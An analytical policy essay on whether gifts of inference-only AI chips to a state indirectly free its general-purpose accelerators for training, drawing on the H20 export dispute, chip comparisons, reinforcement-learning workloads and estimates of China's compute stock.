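# Inference-only chips as a gift: how far they free other chips for training, and how to offset it

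## The argument that inference chips indirectly fund training

An inference-only chip is a processor that can run a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model but cannot usefully train a new one. A state, or a coalition of states, might give such chips to another state as an inducement to join an agreement on AI. The recipient would gain the use of the technology without receiving hardware suited to training a more dangerous model. However, many possible recipients already own chips that can do both jobs, and use some of them to run models. Once the donated chips take over that work, the recipient can move its own chips to training, so the gift can increase training indirectly. This is the substitution effect, and much of the case for or against such a gift depends on its size.

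### Training, inference and accelerators

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training means computing them. The developer's computers repeatedly run text or other data through the model, compare the output with the desired result, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Later stages also count as training if they change the weights, as in reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards the model for good answers. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer a question or write some code.

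Training and serving both need accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, but they place different demands on them. Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that serving skips the backward step of training, so it needs much less arithmetic. Serving depends instead on memory, because a model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read back a stored record of everything that came before. On Somala's figures, a chip producing text uses only about 10% of its arithmetic capacity, against 30 to 50% in training. So a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can be excellent at serving and poor at training, and a chip one generation old may still deliver 60 to 70% of current serving performance.

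A general-purpose accelerator, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill most AI data centres, can both train models and serve them to users. An inference-only chip can only serve them. The most extreme kind is the hardwired chip, which has one model's weights fixed in the silicon. A chip that a company merely markets for inference is not necessarily inference-only, since it may well be able to train.

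### Why offer a state compute for inference alone

The case for offering compute draws on *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report describes a collective action problem. All states might gain from common safety standards, yet each has some reason to ignore them, and a state with a smaller AI sector may fear that joining will hold back its own industry. A donor could give states a reason to join by making access to AI's benefits conditional on it. The report's precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. The report also suggests that a state has less reason to race if it expects a share of the benefits, because it loses less by coming second.

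Chips in a recipient's own building are harder to take back than a subscription. This matters because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a leading AI state could break its promises, and a recipient that had planned around them might end up more dependent than before. But they also cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard and tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Inference-only chips would give the recipient something of value that can't itself train models, but they might still narrow the gap in the ability to build models through the substitution effect, in which the recipient moves inference onto them and uses its other chips for training.

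Inference-only chips are safest to offer to a state with hardly any accelerators, because it has few other chips to move from inference to training. But such a state was not about to train a leading model anyway, so its signature on an agreement to limit training changes little. The states whose signatures matter most already have chips they could move to training.

### Four premises and a recipient with ten chips

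The argument that a gift of inference-only chips adds to training has four premises:

1. The recipient already has general-purpose accelerators.
2. Some of them are serving models.
3. The donated chips can take over that serving.
4. The recipient wants more training, and can use the released accelerators for it.

Suppose a recipient has ten general-purpose accelerators, six used for inference and four for training. A donor supplies enough inference-only chips to take over the work of the six. The recipient then moves those six to training, which increases its training capacity from four accelerators to ten. Inspecting the donated chips would not reveal this change, because they would all be running inference as the donor promised.

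Had the recipient owned no accelerators, there would be nothing to move, and the whole gift would go into serving that did not exist before. (It might have been renting computing time abroad. Then the gift saves money, which can buy training in turn, but that is a slower and leakier route.)

The gift also moves no accelerators into training if all ten were already there. The donated chips then give the recipient a service it previously lacked. But the recipient's plans matter as well as its present use. If it was about to take six accelerators out of training to launch a public chatbot, it can now leave them where they are. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the gift has added six accelerators to training, even though nobody looking at the data centre would have seen a change.

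The third premise depends partly on engineering and partly on trust. If the donated chips run only a model that the recipient's ministries and firms do not want, all six accelerators stay on inference. If the chips can take over half the work, three accelerators move to training, raising the number there from four to seven. A state may also refuse to run sensitive work on a rival's hardware. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over the risk that someone abroad could control its chips remotely, according to ChinaTalk's August podcast *EMERGENCY POD*. The historian Chris Miller, a guest, thought the alarm might be partly sincere and partly a way to push Chinese firms towards domestic chips or put pressure on Nvidia, so the summons is weak evidence that a recipient would leave donated chips idle.

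The recipient may also be unable to use the freed accelerators for training, because it lacks the electricity or engineers for larger runs or because the chips are in the wrong places. Somala reports that many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were collections of disconnected chips at different sites, which is tolerable for serving but bad for training a leading model. In the ten-chip case, if the six freed accelerators were in six different cities, they would probably keep serving, and the recipient would have twice its original serving capacity but still only four accelerators in training.

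A donor could in principle count the recipient's accelerators and find out what they are used for. It is harder to establish what the recipient wants, but a state that bargains hard over a limit on training very likely wants to train. The weaker part of the last premise is the assumption that the released chips are suitable for training.

### The H20 dispute

The argument developed in a dispute over selling chips to China rather than giving them away. After the United States tightened its export controls in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the new limits. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, told ChinaTalk that the controls limited arithmetic speed but not memory speed, so Nvidia gave the chip about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of its H100 and the best memory available. *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington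 think tank, put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, although US rules barred the H100 from China. It also reported pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for roughly 1.3 million chips, worth more than $16 billion.

The Trump administration stopped the sales that same month, reversed itself in July, and in August settled on taking 15% of the revenue. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, defended the reversal by calling the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip" (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*, 2025). The administration also made a commercial argument, summarised in Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, that a ban would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei its large home market. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* adds that a shortage of chips would spur AI investment inside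 China.

Most of the opposition rested on arguments other than substitution. In a letter of 28 July published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), twenty former officials and policy analysts objected that inference now drives progress at the frontier, and that every H20 used up components and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American developers. The idea that one chip can free another was less prominent. Somala, writing while the H20 was still on sale, observed that Chinese firms could serve open models on idle and scattered GPUs and so keep their scarce high-quality chips for developing new ones. Foreign inference chips would add to the capacity available for serving models and so free more of the high-quality chips, which is the substitution effect.

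*A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, in which Anton Leicht reconstructs the best argument for the sales without committing himself to it, lists this argument among the objections. H20s would let Chinese firms return smuggled training chips to training when they currently had to use them for inference. Leicht does not estimate how many smuggled chips were being used for inference, but the size of the effect depends on that number, because H20s cannot free a chip that is already training. According to press reports in December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training on smuggled Nvidia chips, though the reports do not show that all such chips were used for training. Outsiders could hardly see how Chinese data centres divided their chips between training and inference.

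The dispute over the H20 is the source of the argument, but the H20 trade could not have given a clean measurement of the effect. Nvidia sold the H20 for inference, but the chip can also train. The think tank Institute for Progress concluded from Tencent's own reports that the company may have used H20s to train a model named Hunyuan-Large. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, repeated the claim in a letter to the commerce secretary on 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He cited the think tank, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Inference also feeds training directly, because developers train models on text that models generate, and reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of model answers to score. If Chinese training had surged after a large delivery, an observer could not have said whether the H20s had done the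 training themselves, supplied data for it, or taken over serving and released other chips.

A better test of the argument nearly came in March 2026, when Freifeld, Cherney and Mo (2026), in *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales*, reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of the Groq chip, an inference product, that it could sell in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, called the story "totally false", according to Tom’s Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). By then the debate in Washington had shifted to the H200, a stronger chip that can be used for both training and inference. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that President Trump opened the way to H200 sales in December 2025, and that in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications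 case by case, limiting shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers. It also reports that Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China, without saying why.

### The total compute view and Leicht's reply

If chips can be moved between inference and training, a control that covers only training chips won't fully limit training. One response is what Leicht calls the "total compute" model, in which export controls aim to keep China's whole stock of computing power below some threshold. Moolenaar came close to this position in December 2025, when he wrote to the commerce secretary again for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), this time about the H200. He called aggregate compute the most decisive factor in advanced AI development, and noted that Huawei's best server beat Nvidia's only by using more than five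 times as many chips. Heim accepts a broad measure for a more practical reason. He told ChinaTalk that a rule blocking only training is very hard to write because techniques change so fast, and that more chips meanwhile mean more capacity for both training and deployment.

The Institute for Progress has quantified this view using the B30A, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the company hoped to sell to China. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China if all exports were banned in 2026 and there was no smuggling, but less than four times as much if B30A sales were approved. Adding up all computing power in this way introduces little error for a chip that trains well. For an inference-only chip, it assumes the point in dispute, that a recipient can convert serving capacity into training capacity one for one.

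Leicht replies that a ceiling on China's total compute could provoke retaliation. Since 2022, he argues, American policy has targeted China's ability to build frontier models and left its wider economy alone, and Beijing has more or less adapted to that. A ceiling on total compute would restrict the wider economy too, because China's published plans call for using AI throughout it, which takes a great deal of inference. The US government itself describes AI as a core driver of future growth, so Leicht expects Beijing to see the ceiling as a limit on China's economy rather than a narrow technical measure. He lists sabotage of American AI projects, controls on rare materials and faster plans for Taiwan among the possible responses, but admits that he cannot predict which Beijing would choose.

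The reply seems right, but it does not rebut the substitution effect. Leicht never denies that H20s would free other chips. A gift of inference capacity is valuable to the recipient because it expands what the economy can do with AI. A cap on all compute would remove that inducement, so any offsetting commitment a donor seeks should apply to training.

Heim suggested renting the chips out instead of selling them, so that the owner could cut off a customer who misbehaves. Leicht likes the idea but doubts that it would satisfy China, since a government that thinks its economy depends on compute will not want that compute in foreign data centres "to be switched off at a moment's notice". Renting also does not prevent substitution. If a state buys inference from a data centre abroad, that frees its accelerators at home just as donated chips would, although the owner can end the arrangement. The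 option has narrowed for China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports an interim US rule of 16 November 2026 meant to keep Chinese companies from using Nvidia's GPUs through overseas data centres.

### Four quantities that set the size of the effect

Released chips need not go to training. Leicht thought the strongest objection to the H20 sales, on the administration's own logic, was that each H20 would free a comparable Huawei chip for China to export. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* makes the same argument about later sales. It also reports that Chinese developers were short of serving capacity: Zhipu AI had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number, and DeepSeek's service kept degrading under load. A company in that position may use new inference chips to serve the customers it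 has been turning away, without moving any of its existing accelerators to training.

So the four premises are better treated as matters of degree, and a donor needs an estimate of four quantities.

The replacement ratio, r, is the number of donated chips needed to do the serving work of one general-purpose accelerator. It is higher for slower donated chips and can be below one for fast ones. The serving stock, S, is the number of general-purpose accelerators the recipient was using for serving before the gift, and is therefore the most that the gift can release from serving. The displacement share, d, is the fraction of the donated capacity that replaces existing serving rather than adding to it. The usable share, u, is the fraction of the released accelerators that the recipient can use effectively for training.

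In the earlier example, the recipient has ten accelerators, six for serving and four for training. If it receives twelve inference chips, and two of them do the work of one accelerator, the gift can replace all six serving accelerators. But if the recipient has a queue of users like Zhipu's and spends half the new capacity on them, the gift frees only three. If one of those is too far from the others to join a training run, two move, and training grows from four accelerators to six, an increase of 50%. Under the simple version of the argument, all six would move and training would grow to ten, an increase of 150%.

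These numbers are invented. Leicht's remark that each H20 frees one comparable Huawei chip implies a replacement ratio of one and a displacement share of 100%. The queues at Zhipu are a reason to think the displacement share is lower than that, at least while demand for serving exceeds supply.

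## What work the donated chips can take over

A donated chip might match a GPU at answering short questions with one model, do a tenth as well on long documents, and be unable to run another model at all. The replacement ratio therefore depends on both the chip and the task, and a donor has to describe the task before measuring the ratio.

### Setting the replacement ratio

For one kind of work, the donor specifies the model, the acceptable loss of quality, the length of the prompts and the speed at which each user must receive text. Engineers then run that service on both chips and count tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes:

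r = tokens per second from one general-purpose accelerator ÷ tokens per second from one donated chip

If the recipient's accelerator produces 6,000 tokens per second and the donated chip 2,000, r is 3.

The speed at which a donated chip is compared with a GPU can greatly change the result. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, explains that an accelerator produces more text in total when it handles many requests together, but each user then usually waits longer for each token. A chip designed for fast replies can outperform a GPU when users need that speed, yet fall behind it when slower replies are acceptable. A manufacturer can pick the speed at which its chip compares best, so the donor should use the speed that the recipient's users get now.

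Most recipients run several kinds of work at once, so the number of accelerators released has to be calculated for each kind and then added up. Suppose r, the number of donated chips needed to replace one accelerator, is 2 for short chats and 8 for long documents. If the recipient puts 600 donated chips on chats and 400 on documents, the gift releases 300 accelerators from the first job and 50 from the second, or 350 in all. Averaging the two ratios first, weighted by the number of chips, gives 4.4 and a prediction of only 227. The recipient probably won't divide the chips this way, though. If it has enough chat traffic, it will put all 1,000 there and release 500 accelerators. A cautious donor should therefore assume that the recipient will use the chips where they release the most accelerators.

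The donated chips can't do some kinds of work. That work has no replacement ratio, so the donor should exclude the accelerators doing it from the serving stock. If 600 accelerators are serving models but only 200 of them run a model that the donated chips support, the gift can release at most 200, however many chips arrive.

### Huawei's Ascend against Nvidia's GB300

Cunningham (2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three to five Huawei Ascend accelerators in inference, but eight to ten in training a leading model. The estimates appear in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis written with the newsletter Tech Buzz China. It was prompted by a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's.

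The GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of the newest Ascend but only about twice its memory capacity and bandwidth, so the gap is narrower in inference. Training also requires the whole cluster to exchange updates continuously, so slow connections and failed chips are a bigger problem for Huawei in training than in inference.

Both ranges are modelled estimates, as nobody ran the two chips side by side on the same work. The training range depends partly on how much of the Ascend's theoretical computing power a developer can use, and Cunningham takes Huawei's own reported figure of roughly 30%. The inference estimate needs a similar correction. In theory, 16,000 Ascends could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, but Cunningham thinks 3.1 to 4.8 trillion is more realistic after accounting for downtime and uneven demand. A donor who uses the theoretical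 figure for one chip and the realistic figure for the other will get the ratio badly wrong.

The Ascend is not an inference-only chip. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says that it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Cunningham thinks they were probably an older Ascend or something comparable. But the two ranges show why being poor at training is not enough to make a donated chip harmless. Suppose a recipient that serves its models on GB300s receives 3,600 Ascends. If it trains on them directly, at nine to one, they are worth 400 GB300s. If it uses them for serving, at four to one, they release 900. The indirect route yields more than twice as much training capacity, and between 1.6 and 3.3 times as much across Cunningham's ranges. (DeepSeek itself still appears to keep its Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.)

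Electricity may limit how many GB300s the recipient can move to training. Cunningham estimates that the newest Ascend uses about as much energy per token as a GB300. If so, the donated chips would draw roughly as much power as the GB300s did for the same work, and the recipient would need additional power to run the GB300s on training.

### Programmable inference chips

Some chips specialise in inference but can still load any model the owner chooses. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 such chips, each with 500 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, according to Nvidia. This memory makes replies quick, but large models need many chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes. That is the fast memory of 1,000 chips, or about four racks, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations.

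Nvidia designed the LPX to work beside GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt, which takes a lot of parallel arithmetic, and for each new token they do the part of the calculation that uses all the earlier text. The LPX does much of the rest. Nvidia advises customers to keep batch jobs and long-context work, where total output matters more than fast replies, on the GPUs. It claims that the LPX and new GPUs together produce up to 35 times as much output per megawatt as an older GPU system at 400 tokens per second for each user, which is a demanding speed. It doesn't give a figure for how many GPUs the LPX alone could replace.

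For a chip like this, which runs alongside GPUs, the donor should count as freed only the accelerators that the recipient can move to other work. If a service needed ten GPUs before the gift and needs four alongside the donated chips afterwards, the gift has freed six. The pairing also matters for the disputed report that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for China. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia could not sell its newest GPUs there, and might have to sell the Groq chips separately or bundle them with older GPUs. Donating such a bundle would give the recipient general-purpose accelerators as well as inference chips.

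The greater difficulty is that a programmable chip may be able to train. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that developers could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without significant effort, and cite a blog post about doing this with Amazon's Inferentia. Companies that design inference chips have no reason to make them bad at training. To count as inference-only under an agreement, a chip would have to be too inefficient for practical training, even by a state's engineers and even with training methods that nobody has invented yet. Scher and Thiergart expect such a chip to take at least two years to develop and test before mass production, and warn that making one may be effectively impossible.

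### Chips for one architecture

A more restricted chip runs only one architecture, or general model design, such as the transformer used in most current language models. Scher and Thiergart list Etched's Sohu, a transformer chip, among the available inference products. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a broader family of inference chips that support a fixed or nearly fixed set of operations and give the programmer little control over their order.

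A donated chip can usually keep serving a model after an update, because updates often change only the weights. DeepSeek's V4-Flash release of July 2026, for instance, kept the architecture and size of the April preview and improved on it through further training, according to Cunningham. A chip that could run the preview should be able to load the update. But an older chip with a fixed order of operations might not be able to run a redesigned model such as Meituan's 1.6-trillion-weight LongCat, which processes only part of its context at each step and stores common word patterns in a separate block. The recipient would then keep that model on GPUs, and the share of its serving that donated chips could take over would shrink as model designs changed.

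The restriction also makes training harder. Scher and Thiergart think some existing chips may already be unsuitable for it, because they carry out operations in the order that inference needs and lack the operations for the backward step. But they say a capable developer could do the missing operations on other chips, or approximate them. Any recipient for whom substitution is a worry already owns those other chips. So a donor's engineers should test a candidate chip alongside GPUs to see whether it makes a training run noticeably faster, since a chip that can't train a model alone may still speed up training this way.

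### Chips with one model built in

The hardwired chip is the hardest to misuse for training. The proposal *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) compares it to an old game cartridge and argues that the flexibility needed for training is wasted on an inference chip. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has made a working example, the HC1, with the open model Llama 3.1 8B built into it. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that permanent memory holds the weights, while a separate rewritable memory holds the user's conversation and small adjustments. Running a different model requires a new version of the chip with two of its metal layers changed, which takes about two months.

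*The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Bajic, reports that the company's HC1 chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times the previous best, and costs a twentieth as much to build. These figures don't show how many GPUs an HC1 could replace, because a GPU serves many users at once and speed for one user is a poor guide to total output. Taalas ran the tests itself, with prompts and replies of about a thousand tokens each, so the results don't cover long documents. Bajic also acknowledges some loss of quality, because the chip stores many of the weights in only three bits.

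*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) makes a much larger claim, that a hardwired system has 5,555 times the throughput of an Nvidia H100. If that were right, r would be close to zero, and one system could release thousands of accelerators, but only if thousands were serving the model built into it. For hardwired chips, r therefore hardly matters, and the donor should ask how much of the recipient's serving uses that model or could switch to it.

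That share is likely to fall as users move to newer models. The chip can run only Llama 3.1, which dates from mid-2024 and which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls quite old for AI. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a software update can't replace the built-in model. The recipient therefore has to serve newer models on its own accelerators, unless the donor keeps sending new chips. A donor may welcome this dependence, since it can stop sending chips if the recipient breaks its promises.

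The chips could in principle run larger models. The Next Platform estimates that DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 35 cards. Taalas planned to put a leading model on its next generation of chips by the winter. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, has since bought Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own GPUs rather than replace them (AMD, 2026). By November, AMD had not said which products would use the technology, or when.

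A hardwired chip also physically contains the model's weights. A recipient that managed to read them out could load them onto its GPUs and continue training the model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that fixing weights in silicon makes extracting them 25 times as expensive as copying them from ordinary storage. The risk disappears if the donor uses an open model like Llama, which anybody can already download.

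### The inference inside training

So far the donated chips have replaced accelerators that serve users. They might also take over the inference done during training, which includes writing and scoring attempts in reinforcement learning, producing synthetic data (text that models write to train other models), and testing each new version on long series of questions. Cunningham notes that much of this needs the same kind of hardware as ordinary serving.

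Reinforcement learning shows most clearly which work the donated chips can and cannot take over. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of one training step. A developer might have its model attempt each of 512 mathematics problems 16 times, for a total of 8,192 attempts. That is about the batch size that *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives as typical for a model with 32 billion weights.

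1. **Choosing the problems.** This takes almost no computing, and an ordinary processor can do it.
2. **Generating the attempts.** The current version of the model writes all 8,192. An inference-only chip can do this if the developer can load new weights onto it at every step. A hardwired chip cannot.
3. **Scoring.** A simple program can check a mathematical answer. Where no such program exists, another model judges the attempts, and any inference-only chip that runs a suitable model can do the judging, including a hardwired one.
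4. **Updating the weights.** In one common method, the developer takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The backward step then changes the weights to make the right attempts more likely. This needs general-purpose accelerators.
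5. **Copying the new weights** to the chips that generate, after which the next step begins.

Generating attempts for training also has stricter requirements than ordinary serving, because the update uses the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Gholipour and colleagues warn that two systems with identical weights can calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the training in a way that is hard to notice. A donated chip that stores numbers at low precision may therefore be good enough for serving users but produce poor attempts for training.

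### How much of the time goes on generating

The measurements vary widely, mainly with the length of the attempts. Gholipour and colleagues timed the first 60 steps of their training run and found that generation took 49% of the average step, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *RollPacker* (2025) gives 71% for generation, 7% for scoring by a model and 22% for updating. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes up to 70% of the computing resources when an attempt can run to 16,000 tokens, and that memory bandwidth is the main constraint, as it is in serving. Also at a maximum of 16,000 tokens, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, rising above 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.

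Most of these figures are shares of time, including time when chips sit idle. When the developer waits for every attempt to finish before updating the model, chips that finish early must wait for the longest attempt. So a 91% share of the time doesn't mean a 91% share of the useful arithmetic.

Still, donated chips could save a developer the time that generation takes. If they took over all the generation and kept pace, the developer's own accelerators could spend their whole time on the other parts of the step. By simple division, they would complete up to about twice as many steps at Gholipour's lower figure, 3.4 times as many at *RollPacker*'s, and 11 times as many at the highest 16,000-token figure in *History Rhymes*. Reaching these upper limits requires generation and updating to run at the same time on separate hardware, which recent systems increasingly do, according to *ReFlow* (2026).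 The drawback is that the developer updates the model with attempts from a slightly older version of it, which Gholipour and colleagues point out requires either a limit on the attempts' age or a correction.

A count of accelerators serving the public would leave out this gain. A recipient with no public service might seem to have no accelerators to free up, even if half or more of its reinforcement learning time went to generation that donated chips could do. A donor offering chips that can load new weights should therefore include the accelerators that generate attempts for reinforcement learning in the serving stock.

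### Fixed models as judges and teachers

A hardwired chip can't generate the attempts because the model changes after every step. *SortedRL* reports that generation for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights typically takes 15 to 20 minutes a step. In the two months it takes to make a new Taalas chip, a developer could generate more than 4,000 batches of attempts, each from a slightly different model.

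There are two partial exceptions. The HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the built-in model. A developer could in principle train only the adapter, on GPUs, and reload it onto the chip after every training step. Taalas presents adapters as a way to customise the model and does not describe this use. A donor who wanted to rule it out could ask for chips without adapter support.

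The other exception is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and a larger one checks them together. This is faster than having the larger model generate them one at a time. Nvidia suggests using the LPX for the predictions. A hardwired chip could do the same for a model in training, while GPUs running the latest weights did the checking. The predictions would probably get worse as the model diverged from the version built into the chip, and the GPUs would still be needed for checking, so this would speed up generation without fully taking it over.

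Judging is easier to hand over to donated chips, because the developer usually wants a judge that stays the same. But it is a small part of the work. By *RollPacker*'s figures, moving all the scoring to them would save 7% of training time, allowing about 8% more steps. A hardwired chip could also mark the answers in evaluations, but the new model would have to write them on other hardware.

A hardwired chip could do more for training by generating data. It could write worked solutions or sample conversations continuously, and the recipient could train its own model on them. How much that helps depends on how good the built-in model is. Data from an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 would be of little use to a state that already builds its own models, while data from a leading closed model might help a good deal. If the donor instead uses an open model that the recipient can already run, the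 chips make the data cheaper to produce but no better.

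## Counting the recipient's general-purpose chips and what they do now

A gift of inference-only chips, however large, cannot free more general-purpose chips than the recipient currently uses for serving. That number, S, therefore limits the gift's short-run effect, even if the donor has badly misjudged the replacement ratio.

The limit rises over time if the recipient's number of users is growing, because the donated chips also spare the recipient from moving accelerators to serving later. Nick Corvino, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates that worldwide use of AI tokens is growing about fivefold a year. At anything near that rate, a count of the accelerators used for serving goes out of date within months, so a donor who plans deliveries over several years also needs a forecast.

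An inventory has five steps:

1. Count the accelerators that the recipient's government, companies and universities own.
2. Add the chips they rent abroad, and leave out chips on the recipient's territory that foreign tenants use.
3. Estimate the chips that nobody has declared.
4. Convert the different models of chip to a common unit.
5. Work out how much of the total goes to serving, training and research, and how much stands idle.

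A chip registry that both sides trusted would shorten the work. China's case shows how much outsiders can establish without one.

### China's stock

Estimates for China use the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from a research institute that tracks AI computing, defines it as the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, on paper, divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100. In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria used this unit in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* to add up sales records, company reports, smuggling cases and known leases:

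| Part of the stock | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident in his estimate of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smuggled and rented chips. He did not subtract chips that had burnt out.

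Later totals are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put China's stock at 4.6 million H100e, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report. The following month ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips came to about 1.2 million H100e, a fifth of the total, which implies about six million in all. The rented part had hardly changed since April, so the chips inside China would have had to grow from 1.8 million to nearly five million in seven months. Much of that rise probably comes from ChinaTalk's new model rather than new chips. For a donor, the total is uncertain by a factor of about two, not counting any uncertainty about how the chips are used.

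### Chips rented abroad

A count of the chips in China would miss the ones that matter most for training. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips accessed remotely in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The developer's distance from the chips should matter little, because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another. Zakaria, however, had doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, cited by ChinaTalk, suggests that six leading Chinese models show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

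Counting by territory can also overstate a country's holdings. About 94% of the tracked overseas capacity at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. A donor who counted every chip in Malaysia would conclude that the country is a large holder, although its government may have no say over what a tenant runs in Johor.

How much compute China rents from American cloud companies is much less certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The low figure adds up the rentals journalists have reported, and the high figure counts everything on the commercial rental market. King thinks the true amount is probably near the low figure.

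Rented chips belong in the serving stock if they serve the recipient's users. Once donated chips take over that work, the recipient can train on the rented ones or end the lease and keep the money. The inventory should list rented chips separately, with the end date and permitted uses of each lease, because the recipient can lose access to them quickly. Under the American rule of 16 November 2026, a data centre abroad needs a licence for its chips if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. A person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. If a gift reached such a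 company just after it lost its leases, it would free the company's domestic chips when the company most wanted them for training.

### Undeclared chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on missing chips and the other on resale. The first method adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. It then lowers that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each probably handles. The medians are about 530,000 H100e for the first method and 700,000 for the second. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

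The detection rate accounts for much of that range. Epoch AI takes 25% as its median, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but cannot rule out 10% or 80%. An auditor might narrow the range by comparing a company's imports with the chips at its sites, as in one of Epoch AI's cases. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

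A recipient's government may not know the answer either. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers have little reason to hide from the authorities, but the sales don't give the state a complete list of owners. Missing these chips probably matters less for S than for the total. Corvino thinks that Chinese developers need their best chips, including smuggled Blackwells, for training, so few of those are likely to be used for serving. Undeclared chips are a bigger problem for a donor who wants to cap total training compute.

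### One unit for serving and another for training

The H100e compares chips by how much arithmetic they can do, so it is a better measure of capacity for training than for serving. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s under Zakaria's conversion. But the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, according to the Institute for Progress, so for serving, those H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s.

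The inventory therefore needs two columns. Suppose a gift can do the serving work of 120,000 H100s. If the recipient uses it to replace H20s, it frees 100,000 of them, which have the training power of about 15,000 H100s. If the recipient has enough H100s serving models, it can free 120,000 of those instead and gain eight times as much training power. The recipient will free its best training chips first, and a donor who knows only the total in H100e cannot tell how many of those chips are used for serving.

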